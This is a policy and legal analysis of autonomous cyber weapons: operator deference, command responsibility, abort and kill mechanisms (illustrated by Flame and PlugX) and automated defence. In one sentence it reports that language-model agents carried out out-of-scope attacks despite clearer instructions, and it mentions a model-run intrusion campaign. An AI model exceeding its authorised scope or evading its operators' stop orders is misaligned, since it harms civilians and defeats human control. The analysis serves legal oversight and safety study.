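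The effect of an operator's deference depends on how accurate the agent is. Suppose an agent classifies 1,000 machines and gets ten wrong. An operator who examines each case independently and catches eight of the errors leaves two, while one who mostly defers and catches two leaves eight. If a better agent gets only one machine wrong and the operator stops checking altogether, one error remains, which is fewer than the careful operator left with the worse agent.

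Deferring to the agent is therefore sometimes reasonable. It becomes dangerous when the agent's accuracy was measured in tests that do not resemble the real network, because an operator who has stopped checking will not notice that the agent is doing worse. An armed force could measure the problem by occasionally inserting a false report into an exercise and counting how many operators catch it. It could also have operators write down their own assessment before they see the agent's.

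The draft UN text on autonomous weapons recognises the need to prevent automation bias. Stop Killer Robots wants states to discuss when the risk would arise during a weapon's use. In a cyber operation, it could arise when the agent proposes a target, asks for approval or reports the damage. A commander who trusts a mistaken report that a server is still running may order a second attack.

### Command responsibility

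Accountability, the last element on Article 36's list, is easiest to assign when someone meant to do wrong. A commander who deliberately uses software to attack civilians is as guilty as one who uses artillery. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) addresses the harder case, in which an agent picks a civilian target that nobody intended. The commander then lacks the intent or knowledge that most war crimes require, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) does not accept recklessness instead.

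Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Courts developed the doctrine for soldiers, but Buchan and Tsagourias extend it to software because an autonomous weapon, like a soldier, acts within a system of orders, supervision and correction. Under Article 28 of the ICC's statute, a court would have to establish the commander's control, knowledge and failure to act, as well as a causal link.

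Under the doctrine of command responsibility, control means that the commander had a real ability to prevent or punish the crime. For software, this depends on the restrictions in its code and on whether the commander can supervise it, change its instructions or switch it off. Control becomes doubtful if the agent works too fast to follow or sits in a network that no signal can reach. An agent that carries out an order badly is still within the command system. The commander is not liable under this doctrine for an agent that pursues a goal of its own outside that system.

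Programmers do not normally share this liability, because they do not decide when to use the weapon or against what. In exceptional cases, a programmer outside the chain of command might control how the weapon operates while the commander controls its use, and a court could hold both responsible. Buchan and Tsagourias would not extend this responsibility to manufacturers or the officials who approved the weapon.

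A commander who knew of the danger, or should have known, must take all necessary and reasonable measures. Before activation, these include having the weapon tested, protecting it from tampering, giving it a list of protected targets and learning its limits. If a flaw in the weapon has already led to a crime, the commander must have the flaw repaired or withdraw the weapon. Nobody has to examine every line of code or predict every action.

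ICC judges have disagreed about the causal link between a commander's failure to act and the crimes. In the case of the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, some looked for a high probability that proper action would have prevented the crimes, while others thought no causal link was necessary. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat the link as established if the commander could have prevented or punished the crimes but did not.

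The officer who placed a long-lived implant may have left the post by the time it acts. Courts have refused to hold a new commander responsible for failing to punish crimes committed under a predecessor. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, and also argue that a new commander who learns of an implant that will cause a crime must try to prevent its activation. This matters more for software than for soldiers, since an implant may outlast several commanders without anyone telling the latest one about it.

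The argument is weakest in claiming that software can commit a crime. A soldier who reasonably mistakes a school for a barracks has generally not committed a war crime, and an agent that mistakes a civilian server for a military one seems in the same position. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the wrongful act is enough for this purpose, even without a guilty mind. They point out that commanders remain responsible when a mentally impaired soldier kills civilians.

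But an impaired soldier may have meant to shoot those people, whereas the agent only misclassified a machine. The Australian Army Research Centre also holds that software is only a tool. If so, it is unclear why software should count as a subordinate, since commanders are not prosecuted for failing to discipline their weapons. Command responsibility fits best where soldiers commit crimes with the software and their commander does nothing.

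### How poor understanding weakens the knowledge condition

Suppose, though, that a court accepts software as a subordinate. The commander's guilt may then depend on how well the agent explains itself.

| What the commander receives | What follows, according to Buchan and Tsagourias |
|---|---|
| A clear report, before the attack, that the agent has selected a civilian network | A court can infer that the commander knew |
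| Reports too incomplete, confusing or voluminous to use | A court cannot infer actual knowledge |
| A clear report an instant before the attack | It is difficult to show that the commander knew in time |
| A report afterwards that reveals a crime | The commander now knows and has to respond |
| News that the agent mistook a civilian network for a military one in an exercise | The commander should have known of the danger |

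This creates a bad incentive for armed forces to accept unreadable logs, because building clear reporting into an agent gives prosecutors evidence of the commander's actual knowledge.

The ICC statute's "should have known" test partly corrects this by requiring commanders to seek information and critically examine what the agent reports. Technical complexity is no excuse either. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* states that a wilful or negligent failure to understand a cyber operation is "never justification for lack of knowledge". Buchan and Tsagourias add that a commander may be at fault for neglecting an available update that would help the agent distinguish civilian networks.

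But under this test, commanders are judged only by what a reasonable commander would have known. The more an agent learns and adapts, the less a court can expect anyone to have foreseen, and a commander who reached a wrong but reasonable conclusion is not guilty. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon without control over it, reliable predictions of its behaviour or prior testing. This shifts the focus to the decision to activate the agent, when the commander could still refuse to use one that nobody understood.

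It is right to consider whether a commander should have found out more, but not every court could do so. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda required that the commander already had some information that gave warning of the crimes. A commander who never asked and received only unreadable reports therefore has a better defence under their test than under the stricter test of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States, Russia and China have not joined the ICC, so its test does not automatically bind their commanders.

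If the records stored before activation included what the experts had told the commander, the commander would find it harder to claim ignorance. In the port case, the developers would record how the agent chooses a server, and the analysts would record that they had watched the network for only a week. A commander who signed both records could not later claim to have believed the survey was complete.

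### The responsibility gap

Courts may be unable to convict anyone for some of the harm. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes two obstacles that compound each other. It is difficult to identify who carried out a cyber attack, and autonomy may mean that no person had the guilty mind that the crime requires. Lawyers call the second problem the responsibility gap.

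Suppose a prosecutor is 90 per cent sure which officer launched an agent and, if it was that officer, 80 per cent sure that the officer knew it would hit civilians. The probability that both are true is 72 per cent. Courts do not calculate guilt this way, but people who put a number on proof "beyond reasonable doubt" generally say 90 to 95 per cent.

Jain thinks the obstacles are sometimes smaller than they look because of how international courts work in practice. Proof beyond reasonable doubt means ruling out other plausible explanations, and courts vary in how strictly they apply it. ICC judges disagree, for instance, about whether to test each piece of evidence separately or weigh all of it together. A server log and an intercepted message may prove little individually but identify an officer when a court considers them together.

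He also cites research in which juries often convicted people they thought only 50 to 75 per cent likely to be guilty. He does not argue for lowering the standard of proof, and the finding points more to wrongful convictions than to a solution. Weighing the evidence as a whole can help identify the person behind an attack, but it cannot establish intent if that person had none.

For the remaining cases, Jain suggests that criminal punishment may be inappropriate and that the warring party should answer for the breach. That is reasonable for a true accident but less satisfactory if a commander ignored warnings, because the state and its taxpayers would bear the penalty instead of the person who took the risk.

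### State responsibility and the duty of care

A state can usually be held responsible without proof of a guilty mind. Since a military unit's use of an agent is legally the state's own act, the responsibility gap largely disappears at the state level. Schmitt explains in *Sovereignty, Intervention, and Autonomous Cyber Capabilities* that a state is also responsible for private hackers and companies that act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

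The duty of care covers more of the remaining cases because a state can breach it before anything goes wrong. It requires a state to make proper efforts, not to guarantee the result. A state may have breached it by giving its operators no training, leaving its commanders without technical advisers or skipping the legal review, even if nobody can explain why the agent chose a civilian server. If the state did everything feasible, it may have met the duty despite the harm.

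The victim still has to trace the attack to the state and show what precautions were missing, usually from records the state holds. Margulies would give states a reason to produce those records. When a state responds to another's attack, whether in self-defence or with lesser countermeasures, he would allow it some leeway over how much harm it causes, provided it had taken feasible precautions. A state that kept no proof of those precautions would risk losing this leeway.

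Margulies would also have states help repair unintended damage. A state whose agent disabled the ferry's schedule would have to supply a software patch if it could, perhaps through a neutral organisation, because few enemies would install software sent directly by the other side. He concedes that this is the least practicable of his proposals and the furthest from existing law. But it could help restore the ferry's schedule, which a conviction years later could not, as long as the attacker is willing to admit which server its agent stopped.

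## Calling off an operation that is under way

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it appears unlawful. Boulanin and colleagues take this to mean that users must do everything feasible to stop the attack. A patch supplied afterwards repairs harm that the attacker might have avoided by stopping in time.

To cancel an operation, operators have to make the software tool stop for good, whereas to suspend it they need the tool to wait inside the network until they decide whether to continue. The defenders may find the tool while it waits.

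### Five conditions for stopping in time

Operators can prevent harm by calling off an autonomous operation only if:

- someone notices the problem;
- someone with the authority to stop the operation decides soon enough;
- the order reaches the software;
- the software obeys it;
- the harm is still avoidable at that point.

An attempt to call off the operation fails if any one of the five conditions does not hold. If each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance of success is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent.

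The steps also have to fit into the time available. In the fuel-logistics example, the commander activates the agent at 02:00 and it releases its payload at 02:20. Suppose an analyst discovers at 02:06 that a hospital orders diesel through the server, and the commander decides at 02:11 to call off the operation. If the agent contacts its operators every 15 minutes, it receives the stop order at 02:15, five minutes before the release. If it contacts them every half hour, the stop order arrives ten minutes after the server has stopped.

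Noticing the problem may be the hardest part, because the agent is often the only source of information about what it is doing. The first people to feel the harm, such as the hospital's purchasing clerk, have no way to alert the attacker. The words "if it becomes apparent" also create a temptation for commanders to avoid monitoring the operation, since they will then see fewer problems. The duty of constant care offers some protection against this.

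Delays in deciding are easier to fix. An armed force can let any duty officer stop an operation without asking the general who approved it. A mistaken stop usually means losing only the operation, which is less serious than the deaths that a mistaken decision to continue may cause.

### How a remote abort works and fails

A remote abort is a command that makes a deployed tool stop or remove itself. Operators often cannot send it directly, because firewalls commonly block connections started from outside the network. Instead, they leave the command on a control server. Each copy of the tool contacts the server at intervals and receives the command the next time it does.

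A tool in an isolated network has no such return channel. Someone could carry the stop command in on a USB stick, but they would need access to the building and might arrive too late.

Where a channel exists, each use of it may reveal the tool. Suppose each contact has a 0.1 per cent chance of attracting a defender's attention. A tool that makes contact hourly for 90 days makes 2,160 contacts, which gives the defenders about an 88 per cent chance of noticing it. Daily contact reduces that to about 9 per cent, but an abort command may then wait up to 24 hours. The calculation assumes that the contacts are independent, but in practice a defender who recognises the traffic once will probably recognise it every time.

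Some copies may never receive the command because their computers are switched off or an administrator has blocked the server's address without finding the tool. Others may receive it but fail to carry it out because the removal code contains a mistake. A written order to stop may not be enough for an agent built on a language model, because clearer instructions did not end out-of-scope attacks in AISI's tests. Developers can put the stop in the ordinary program that runs the agent's steps, so that it works whatever the model generates next.

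The tool also needs to leave systems in a safe state when it stops. If it has switched off a factory's alarms, for example, an abort has to turn them back on before removing the software.

Some effects, such as wiping a disk, finish too quickly for an abort to stop them, but an abort can still protect machines that the tool has not reached. In an operation against 300 computers, stopping after 40 protects the other 260.

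### The removal of Flame in 2012

Flame was a spying program that security companies exposed in late May 2012. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the Washington Post reported in June that American and Israeli agencies had developed it together. Securelist's *Full Analysis of Flame's Command & Control servers*, a study by the Russian security company Kaspersky, reports that in one week that spring a single control server received connections from 5,377 internet addresses, including 3,702 in Iran and 1,280 in Sudan.

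Soon after Flame was exposed, some of its control servers sent a removal module to the infected computers that contacted them. The Register (2012) reported that the module deleted more than 160 files and four folders, then overwrote the disk with random characters to hide what had been there. Symantec captured the command on decoy computers set up to attract malicious software, which gave analysts a list of files to look for.

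The operators may have begun to withdraw before the public knew about Flame. The removal module was dated 9 May. Securelist found that on 14 May someone had put a file on one server that would send a removal module to any connecting machine that had no other instructions waiting. Operators could also set the order of commands, for example to collect all the data and then remove the program.

IT World Canada reported that Flame already had a removal function called SUICIDE, and that Symantec did not know why the operators used a new module instead. A second method may have helped, but both required the infected computer to contact a server that the operators still controlled, and they had locked themselves out of one server by mistake. Two of their clean-up scripts also failed because of simple mistakes. One was supposed to delete itself after wiping the server's logs but contained the wrong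 file name, and the other, a scheduled task, pointed to the wrong folder and never ran.

These mistakes show that a skilled and well-funded team can get its clean-up code wrong, probably because such code is run less often than the code that carries out the operation. The mistakes affected the servers, so they do not show that the removal failed on victims' computers.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the computers that the command cleaned. In eWeek's *Flame Communicated Through 85 Domains, Security Researchers Find*, a Kaspersky researcher said that some victims had somehow received a newer version while the known control servers were down, so there may have been another way to reach infected computers. If copies could update one another, an abort sent through the servers might have missed some copies.

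The removal did not end the project either. Schneier (2019), in *New Version of Flame Malware Discovered*, noted that Flame's makers had rewritten it and brought it back. According to ITPro's *Complex Flame malware ‘faked its own death’*, Flame stayed active for several more years. The case is good evidence that operators can withdraw software from machines they can still reach. It offers little evidence about protecting civilians, because Flame was an espionage tool and its operators seem to have wanted to hide their work.

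### The deletion of PlugX from American computers

People other than those who started an operation can call it off. PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers remotely. One version copies itself onto USB sticks and spreads to the next computer they are plugged into. The FBI attributes that version to Mustang Panda, a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state.

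Every copy of this version contacted the same internet address for instructions. In September 2023, after the address had stopped answering, two researchers from the French security company Sekoia took it over for seven dollars. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that their server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. Over six months they counted requests from more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries, and on a typical day they saw 90,000 to 100,000 addresses. The daily figure better indicates how many infections were active, because many computers change address over time.

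PlugX could not reliably verify who had sent a command. Aimé and Meslay warned that anyone who owned the server or could intercept its traffic could send arbitrary commands to the infected computers. A criminal who controlled the address could have misused the infections, but its new owners could end them, because one command made PlugX delete itself.

Police used the self-delete command to remove PlugX. In the United States, the operation had deleted it from about 4,258 computers and networks by the time the last of nine warrants expired on 3 January 2025, according to the Department of Justice's announcement later that month, *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

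An FBI agent explained the method in the Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*. A French police agency had gained access to the control server. When an infected computer contacted it, the investigators first requested the computer's address. If the address was American, the server sent a command that deleted the malware, its files and the settings that started it. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions.

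The command could reach only computers that contacted the server, so the investigators kept repeating the process from August. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. Dividing 4,258 by that number would not give a success rate, because one computer may have used many addresses and a whole office may share one.

The FBI also asked the court to delay telling the owners, because it feared that publicity would prompt the hackers to change the program and keep control of the remaining machines. An outsider trying to stop an operation may therefore need to keep the attempt secret, even from the people it is meant to protect.

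Other countries faced the question of who had the right to send such a command. Sekoia offered to let each government decide for the networks in its own territory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 were interested in active removal and ten carried it out. The campaign sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, an average of almost 11 per address.

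The messages could not eradicate the worm. Security Affairs reported that, according to Sekoia, it was also in isolated networks and on USB sticks that were not plugged in. The self-delete command cleaned the computer but left a connected stick infected, so the computer could catch PlugX again the same day. The researchers devised a second method that also cleaned connected sticks, but it rearranged the owner's files, and the campaign mostly used the simpler command.

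A military developer would want to keep outsiders from using the tool's command channel. The tool could reject any command without a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. But if PlugX had required signatures, the police could not have used its self-delete command without the hackers' key. A developer could give the stop command its own key, useless for anything else, and the state could hand that key to the victim or a neutral organisation after a war, because handing it over earlier would let the enemy end the operation at will.

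### Stopping without an abort command

Where operators cannot rely on an abort command, they have three main alternatives. Each costs the operation something, as an abort channel does.

| Method | What it protects | Cost to the operation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote abort | Whatever the tool has not yet harmed when the command arrives | Traffic that may reveal the tool | The tool carries on if the link fails |
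| Permission that expires | Whatever the tool has not yet harmed when permission runs out | The tool may stop because a renewal went astray | Renewals need a way in |
| Stopping when in doubt | People and systems whose presence the software can detect | Missed targets | The software may be confident and wrong |
| Reversible effects | Systems and data after the payload has run | The enemy may recover sooner | Nobody can give back lost time |

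#### Permission that expires

Some tools run only while their operators keep renewing their permission, so the operators can call off the operation by letting the permission expire. Such a tool also stops if the enemy cuts the link, whereas a tool that waits for an abort command would keep running.

A tool that needs regular renewals to keep running can stop by accident. Suppose operators send a renewal every day and each has a 98 per cent chance of arriving. If the tool stops after one missed renewal, it has about a 55 per cent chance of lasting 30 days. If it stops only after three misses in a row, the chance of an accidental stop over the same period falls to about 0.02 per cent, but a deliberate stop can take three days. Real outages tend to persist, so several misses in a row are more likely than this calculation suggests.

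Commanders can set the renewal interval according to what the tool might do. A permission could last a month for an implant that only waits, while a payload aimed at a shared server might need one issued within the past hour. If the tool is in an isolated network, someone has to carry the renewals in. Otherwise, the tool stops when its first permission expires, as it would with a kill date.

#### Stopping when in doubt

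Software can also stop itself when its surroundings differ from what its operators expected. The legal scholars Antonio Coco and Talita Dias suggest requiring AI-enabled systems to reach a minimum level of accuracy before they act, and deactivating them if a critical safety feature degrades. Stopping this way needs no connection, so it can be used in isolated networks, where the other methods work poorly.

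Suppose an agent has classified 100 machines as military, but five of them are civilian. It does not attack the 20 machines it is least confident about, which include four of the five civilian ones. This rule spares those four but also leaves 16 military machines running. The agent still attacks the fifth civilian machine because it is confident that the machine is military.

The agent beside the fuel-logistics server would have detected no reason for doubt either, because it had no instruction about hospitals. Developers must decide in advance which signs should stop the tool, so this method protects civilians mainly against dangers someone has foreseen.

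If defenders learn what makes a tool stop, they can create that condition throughout their networks to halt it. A researcher did something similar by accident in 2017, when he triggered an off switch in the WannaCry ransomware. Commanders will therefore want to keep these conditions secret and may press developers to remove some of them.

#### Reversible effects

A reversible payload gives people time to correct a mistake after it has run. It could encrypt an army's fuel orders instead of erasing them, with the attackers keeping the key. In the fuel-logistics example, the hospital has diesel for 40 hours, so it need not run out if the attackers learn of the problem after ten hours and can restore the server within another ten.

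The military disadvantage is that the enemy may recover sooner, perhaps by finding the key or because the attackers have to release it to help civilians. Few victims would trust a repair program from their attackers, so a payload that reverses its own effects after a set time may be more useful.

An effect that is reversible in theory may last much longer in practice, and the victim may replace equipment that an update could have restored, as Viasat did. Restoring a hospital's records also does not help a patient who has already received the wrong dose.

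### Does a missing abort make an operation unlawful?

Article 57's duty to stop an attack makes little sense if attackers can escape it by choosing weapons that nobody can stop. The organisation Article 36 concludes from the rule that there should be a way to cancel or suspend an attack. On a strict reading, releasing software that cannot be stopped would itself break the law, even if nothing went wrong.

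Article 57 requires people to stop an attack when a problem becomes apparent, but only if stopping it is feasible. The lack of a way to abort is therefore not enough to make a weapon unlawful. Most ammunition, including artillery shells, cannot be recalled once fired, and armies use it lawfully.

But a shell lands within minutes, while software may act for months. If both targets had the 1 per cent daily chance of a relevant change assumed earlier for a surveyed server, the chance of such a change would be about 7 in a million during a shell's one-minute flight and about 60 per cent over 90 days. In reality the daily rates would differ, because people can walk into a street much faster than a company changes its computer systems. Even so, the commander's judgement may be months old when software acts on it, compared with a minute old when a shell lands.

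Article 36 makes the same distinction and suggests that people may need some ability to intervene in time when a system operates over a longer period. Mines are therefore a better comparison than shells, and states have long required certain mines to become harmless once nobody controls them.

If observers report civilians near the target, an artillery crew cannot recall the shell in the air, but it can hold the next one. An agent that works through 300 machines is more like a bombardment than a single shell. Its operators may be unable to interrupt one payload, but the comparison with artillery does not justify being unable to prevent the next 299.

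Some legal scholars would generally require real-time control over autonomous cyber capabilities during an attack. They allow a narrow exception where people have verified the target beforehand, the target has no connection to civilian systems, the surroundings are stable, and the software behaves predictably and stops in case of doubt. This requirement goes further than the text of Article 57, though the exception describes the safest cases well.

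The duty to choose means that minimise civilian harm is a firmer basis for requiring that an operation can be aborted. If two versions of a tool would achieve the same result and only one can be stopped, the commander should use that one where feasible. A real risk of discovery may justify leaving out the channel for sending a stop command, but not a permission that expires or a check that stops the tool when there is doubt, unless these would also defeat the operation.

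An operation is not unlawful merely because it cannot be called off, but whoever activates the tool must then assess beforehand everything it may do until it stops. A commander can do this for a ten-minute operation inside a closed air-defence network, but hardly anyone could do it for an agent that will operate on rented servers for three months.

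## Automated cyber defence at machine speed

Attackers can survey a network for months and choose when to attack, but defenders have to respond whenever the attack comes, perhaps at night and against software they have never seen. Much of their response is already automatic. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* lists firewalls, virus scanners and programs that detect unusual activity among the defences that routinely run without a person operating them.

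Stroppa calls a defence passive if it works only inside the defended system and active if it reaches outside. This puts blocking a suspicious email in the same category as rewriting a water pump's software. Ordering defences more finely, by how far their effects reach, helps in deciding when a person has to approve an action.

| Defensive action | Who suffers if the software is wrong | Can the defender undo it? | Human approval |
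|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic | Whoever sent or needed the message | Usually within minutes | For the rules, not for each block |
| Isolating one's own machines | People who work with those machines | Yes, apart from the time lost | For critical machines |
| Patching | Everyone who relies on the program | Often, if the machine still starts | Before the patch goes beyond a test group |
| Deceiving the intruder | The defender's own staff, if a decoy fools them | Yes, while it stays inside the network | For the plan, not for each decoy |
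| Acting on third-party machines | Owners who have done nothing wrong | Not reliably | Always, normally with the owner's consent or a court order |
| Striking the source | Whoever owns the computer that looked like the source | Rarely | Always |

### Why people cannot check every alarm

Requiring approval for everything would be simpler, but the number of alarms rules it out. Suppose a network produces one million events a day, such as logins and file changes, and ten of them belong to real intrusions. The defensive software catches all ten and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the harmless events:

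false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are real = 10 / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1 per cent

The software correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of harmless events, yet 99 out of 100 alarms are false because harmless events far outnumber intrusions. A single analyst working around the clock would have about 86 seconds for each alarm, or 29 seconds if all the alarms had to be handled in an eight-hour shift. Spending ten minutes on each alarm would require 21 analysts working full shifts.

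Stricter settings would help by cutting false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per cent, half the alarms would be real, and a single analyst working round the clock would have 72 minutes for each. But software that raises fewer alarms generally misses more intrusions. Alarms also come in bursts, and an attacker can set off harmless ones to hide the one that matters. An analyst who has dismissed 99 false alarms may dismiss the next alarm even if it is real, or approve whatever the software proposes.

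Some attacks also finish before anyone can read the alarm, and hiring more analysts does not solve this problem. Ransomware can encrypt a computer's files in the time it takes an analyst to open the report.

Many intrusions are slower than that, even when software carries them out. In the GTG-1002 campaign, one intrusion took the model one to four hours, so a defender who noticed it early would have had time to phone someone for approval. The case for acting without approval is strong when the threat is a payload or a fast worm such as NotPetya, but much weaker in the earlier stages of an intrusion.

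### Blocking, isolating and deceiving

People seldom need to approve each decision to block traffic. If a filter stops a genuine message, the sender can try again or telephone, and an administrator can release it. People should still approve the rules and limit how much a rule may block and for how long. A filter that rejects a whole country's addresses for a week could cut refugees off from an aid agency.

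Isolation disconnects a computer so that an intruder cannot use it to reach others. If the software isolates an office laptop by mistake, someone loses an hour's work. Disconnecting a computer that monitors patients or regulates pressure in a pipeline may be more dangerous than the intruder. If the software in the example isolated a machine at every alarm, it could wrongly disconnect up to 1,000 machines a day. An attacker could also imitate an intrusion on a hospital's servers to make the hospital's own software disconnect them. People therefore have to decide beforehand which machines the software may never disconnect on its own.

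Deception uses decoys, such as a false server that wastes an intruder's time and reveals their methods. It reaches further than a patch because it is meant to influence someone outside the organisation. Software can safely run decoys by itself. Staff have no reason to open them, so an alarm from a decoy is more likely to be real.

People, rather than automated systems, should make two decisions about deception. One is whether to let an intruder continue so that defenders can watch them, since the intruder may reach real data in the meantime. The other is whether to plant a file that damages the computer of whoever steals and opens it, because this is a strike and the defender cannot know whose computer it will hit. Defenders should also never mark a decoy with the ICRC's digital emblem, because attackers who had fallen for it would stop trusting the emblem on real hospitals.

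### Patching and DARPA's competitions

Writing a patch used to take a specialist days or weeks, so there was little reason to discuss approval at machine speed. DARPA has held two competitions to automate writing patches.

The final of the first contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, took place in August 2016. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* describes seven programs competing on a purpose-built network with no outside connection. They played 96 rounds in about nine hours, going by the start and end times in DARPA's archive. DARPA (2016) confirmed Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, as the winner. Communications of the ACM reports that Mayhem finished about 3 per cent ahead of the runner-up despite an "availability crisis" during the game. Mayhem then came last of 15 in a contest against human hackers.

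Stroppa cites Mayhem as software that could defend a network, identify an intruder and hit back. The competition Mayhem entered is weak evidence for hitting back. All the opponents were known and no bystanders were connected, so a program that attacked could not strike an innocent party.

The second competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, required systems to find and repair flaws in real open-source software, without attacking rivals. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws planted by the organisers (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. In the final they submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at a cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In a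 later analysis, *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 25.

A patch can stop a program from crashing and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to two AI coding agents outside the competition, under ideal conditions, and had people review the patches that passed every automatic test. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches hid the symptom without repairing the cause. One made a picture's edges the wrong colour, and another introduced a fault that gradually used up memory. Both agents used a language model from February 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. The accuracy of the finalists' own patches varied even more, from 23 to 100 per cent.

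The review took two person-weeks, or about 44 minutes per patch if a week has 40 hours. The finalists' systems took almost exactly as long to submit a patch. Human review would therefore roughly double the delay, a real drawback but a bearable one if the defenders can block the route to the flaw in the meantime.

The competition's scoring also encouraged haste. A team lost half the points for a submission by making it just before the deadline instead of immediately, but lost only about 6 per cent of its score on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong. A hospital would weigh speed and accuracy differently.

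Zhang and colleagues found that reliability mattered more than sophistication. The systems that came second and third had stopped working long before the end of the 143-hour final. Another produced more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw and then crashed because it ran out of resources. Armed forces that rely on such systems need people, or at least a separate program, to notice when the defence has stopped.

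The finalists also had to judge 13 reports of possible flaws, five of which were false. Two systems that could assess every report got ten and nine right, respectively. The sample is small, but it suggests that a second program can reduce the number of alarms but is not reliable enough to decide alone how to respond to them.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Defensive software can also do harm when nobody is attacking. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update meant to help its software recognise a new attack technique. The update made the software look for a 21st value when it had only 20, which crashed Windows. Because of a bug, CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the update.

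Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which was quick by human standards but too late for computers that had already installed it. Many could not start normally to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

The failure shows the danger of an error shared by many machines, although it involved no artificial intelligence and no choice of target. Security programs often have deep access to a computer so that an intruder cannot switch them off, and that access let one faulty file disable the whole machine. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 per cent of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The other 99 per cent would have gone without the new protection for that hour.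 CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases.

An automatic patch carries the same danger, so a sensible rule would let software install the patch on a test group but require a person to approve its wider release. For equipment that cannot safely stop, such as a ventilator or a pump controller, a person should approve even the first installation.

NATO has looked at defences that would act with much less help. According to Stroppa, it set up a research group in 2016 on autonomous agents that would watch military networks, detect enemy activity while staying hidden, and then destroy or degrade the enemy's software. Deleting malware from one's own network is a limited action, but concealment is a bigger problem for human control, because an agent that hides its traffic from the enemy will also be hard for its own side to monitor. Administrators would need a reliable list of where the agents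 are and a way to switch them all off.

### Acting on other people's machines

Attackers often work through computers they have hijacked, so the machine sending malicious traffic may belong to someone uninvolved, such as a dentist. A defender who disables it stops the traffic but may also prevent the dentist from taking X-rays, and no alarm contains the information needed to foresee that.

The police operations against Emotet and PlugX show that cleaning up other people's computers can be justified. But investigators took months to prepare those operations, and an automatic defence has no time for that. Software can instead send a request to the computer owner's internet provider, which can contact the customer or filter the traffic. Some providers will respond slowly or not at all, and the defender then has to keep blocking the traffic.

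### MonsterMind and striking the source

Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013, alleged that the agency was developing a programme called MonsterMind. According to Vignard, Snowden said the programme was becoming autonomous and that there were indications it could include an automatic counterstrike against the source of malicious software. Snowden warned that an error could start an accidental war. His account is the only public evidence for the programme, and it does not establish that anyone built the counterstrike.

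False alarms alone would make the design fail. In the earlier example, a system that struck back at every alarm would hit about 100 wrong computers for each intruder. Even if a second check removed 999 of every 1,000 false alarms, the system would still make one wrong strike a day.

Stroppa separates technical attribution, which identifies the machine, from legal attribution, which establishes that a state is responsible. Software can help with the first by tracing an address, but the second depends on evidence that may lie outside computer networks, and on judging how reliable that evidence is. An attacker who wants two other countries to fight has a strong reason to leave a false trail.

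International law offers a state two main justifications for hitting back in peacetime:

- **Self-defence** permits force, but only against an armed attack, and only if force is necessary, proportionate and prompt. Stroppa finds that no state or international organisation has publicly described a cyber operation as an armed attack.
- **Countermeasures** are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, that press a state to stop breaking the law. The injured state must normally call on the other to stop, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may skip the notice in urgent cases. The measure has to be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

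A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country itself breaks the law, even if its mistake was reasonable. It also cannot lawfully use them against criminals who have no connection to a state. Stroppa concludes that autonomous software cannot currently make these judgements. She would cautiously let it carry out retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as refusing traffic from another government's network.

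Two automatic systems responding to each other could make a single error much worse. Suppose a criminal in one country attacks a power company through a hijacked server in a rival state. The power company's country automatically strikes the server. The rival's system registers an attack by a foreign military and strikes back, and the exchange continues until a senior official intervenes. Both governments then have to explain damage that neither ordered. Liivoja and Väljataga note that an American commission on artificial intelligence urged the US government in 2021 to declare a public policy on using AI in cyber operations. A promise not to strike back without a human order would be a useful part of such a policy, though other states could not easily verify it.

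### Two views on delegating defence

In March 2016 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that the department would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, except for "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber and electronic warfare". The department's directive on autonomous weapons, which does not apply to cyber capabilities, did not rule out this exception.

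Stroppa takes almost the opposite view for armed conflict. She holds that when defensive software attacks in response to an incoming operation that nobody planned for, people must keep real-time control at all times. They must judge distinction and proportionality in that situation and be able to call off the attack. Additional Protocol I supports her on one point, because it applies the same rules to offensive and defensive attacks.

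Speed justifies delegating a decision to software only if the fast action prevents the harm. Blocking or isolating usually does, but by the time a counterstrike reaches the source, the payload may have finished. A supporter of Work can reply that a person with 29 seconds per alarm will approve strikes without really judging them, which would make real-time control nominal. That is an argument against making the strike, not for letting software decide on it.

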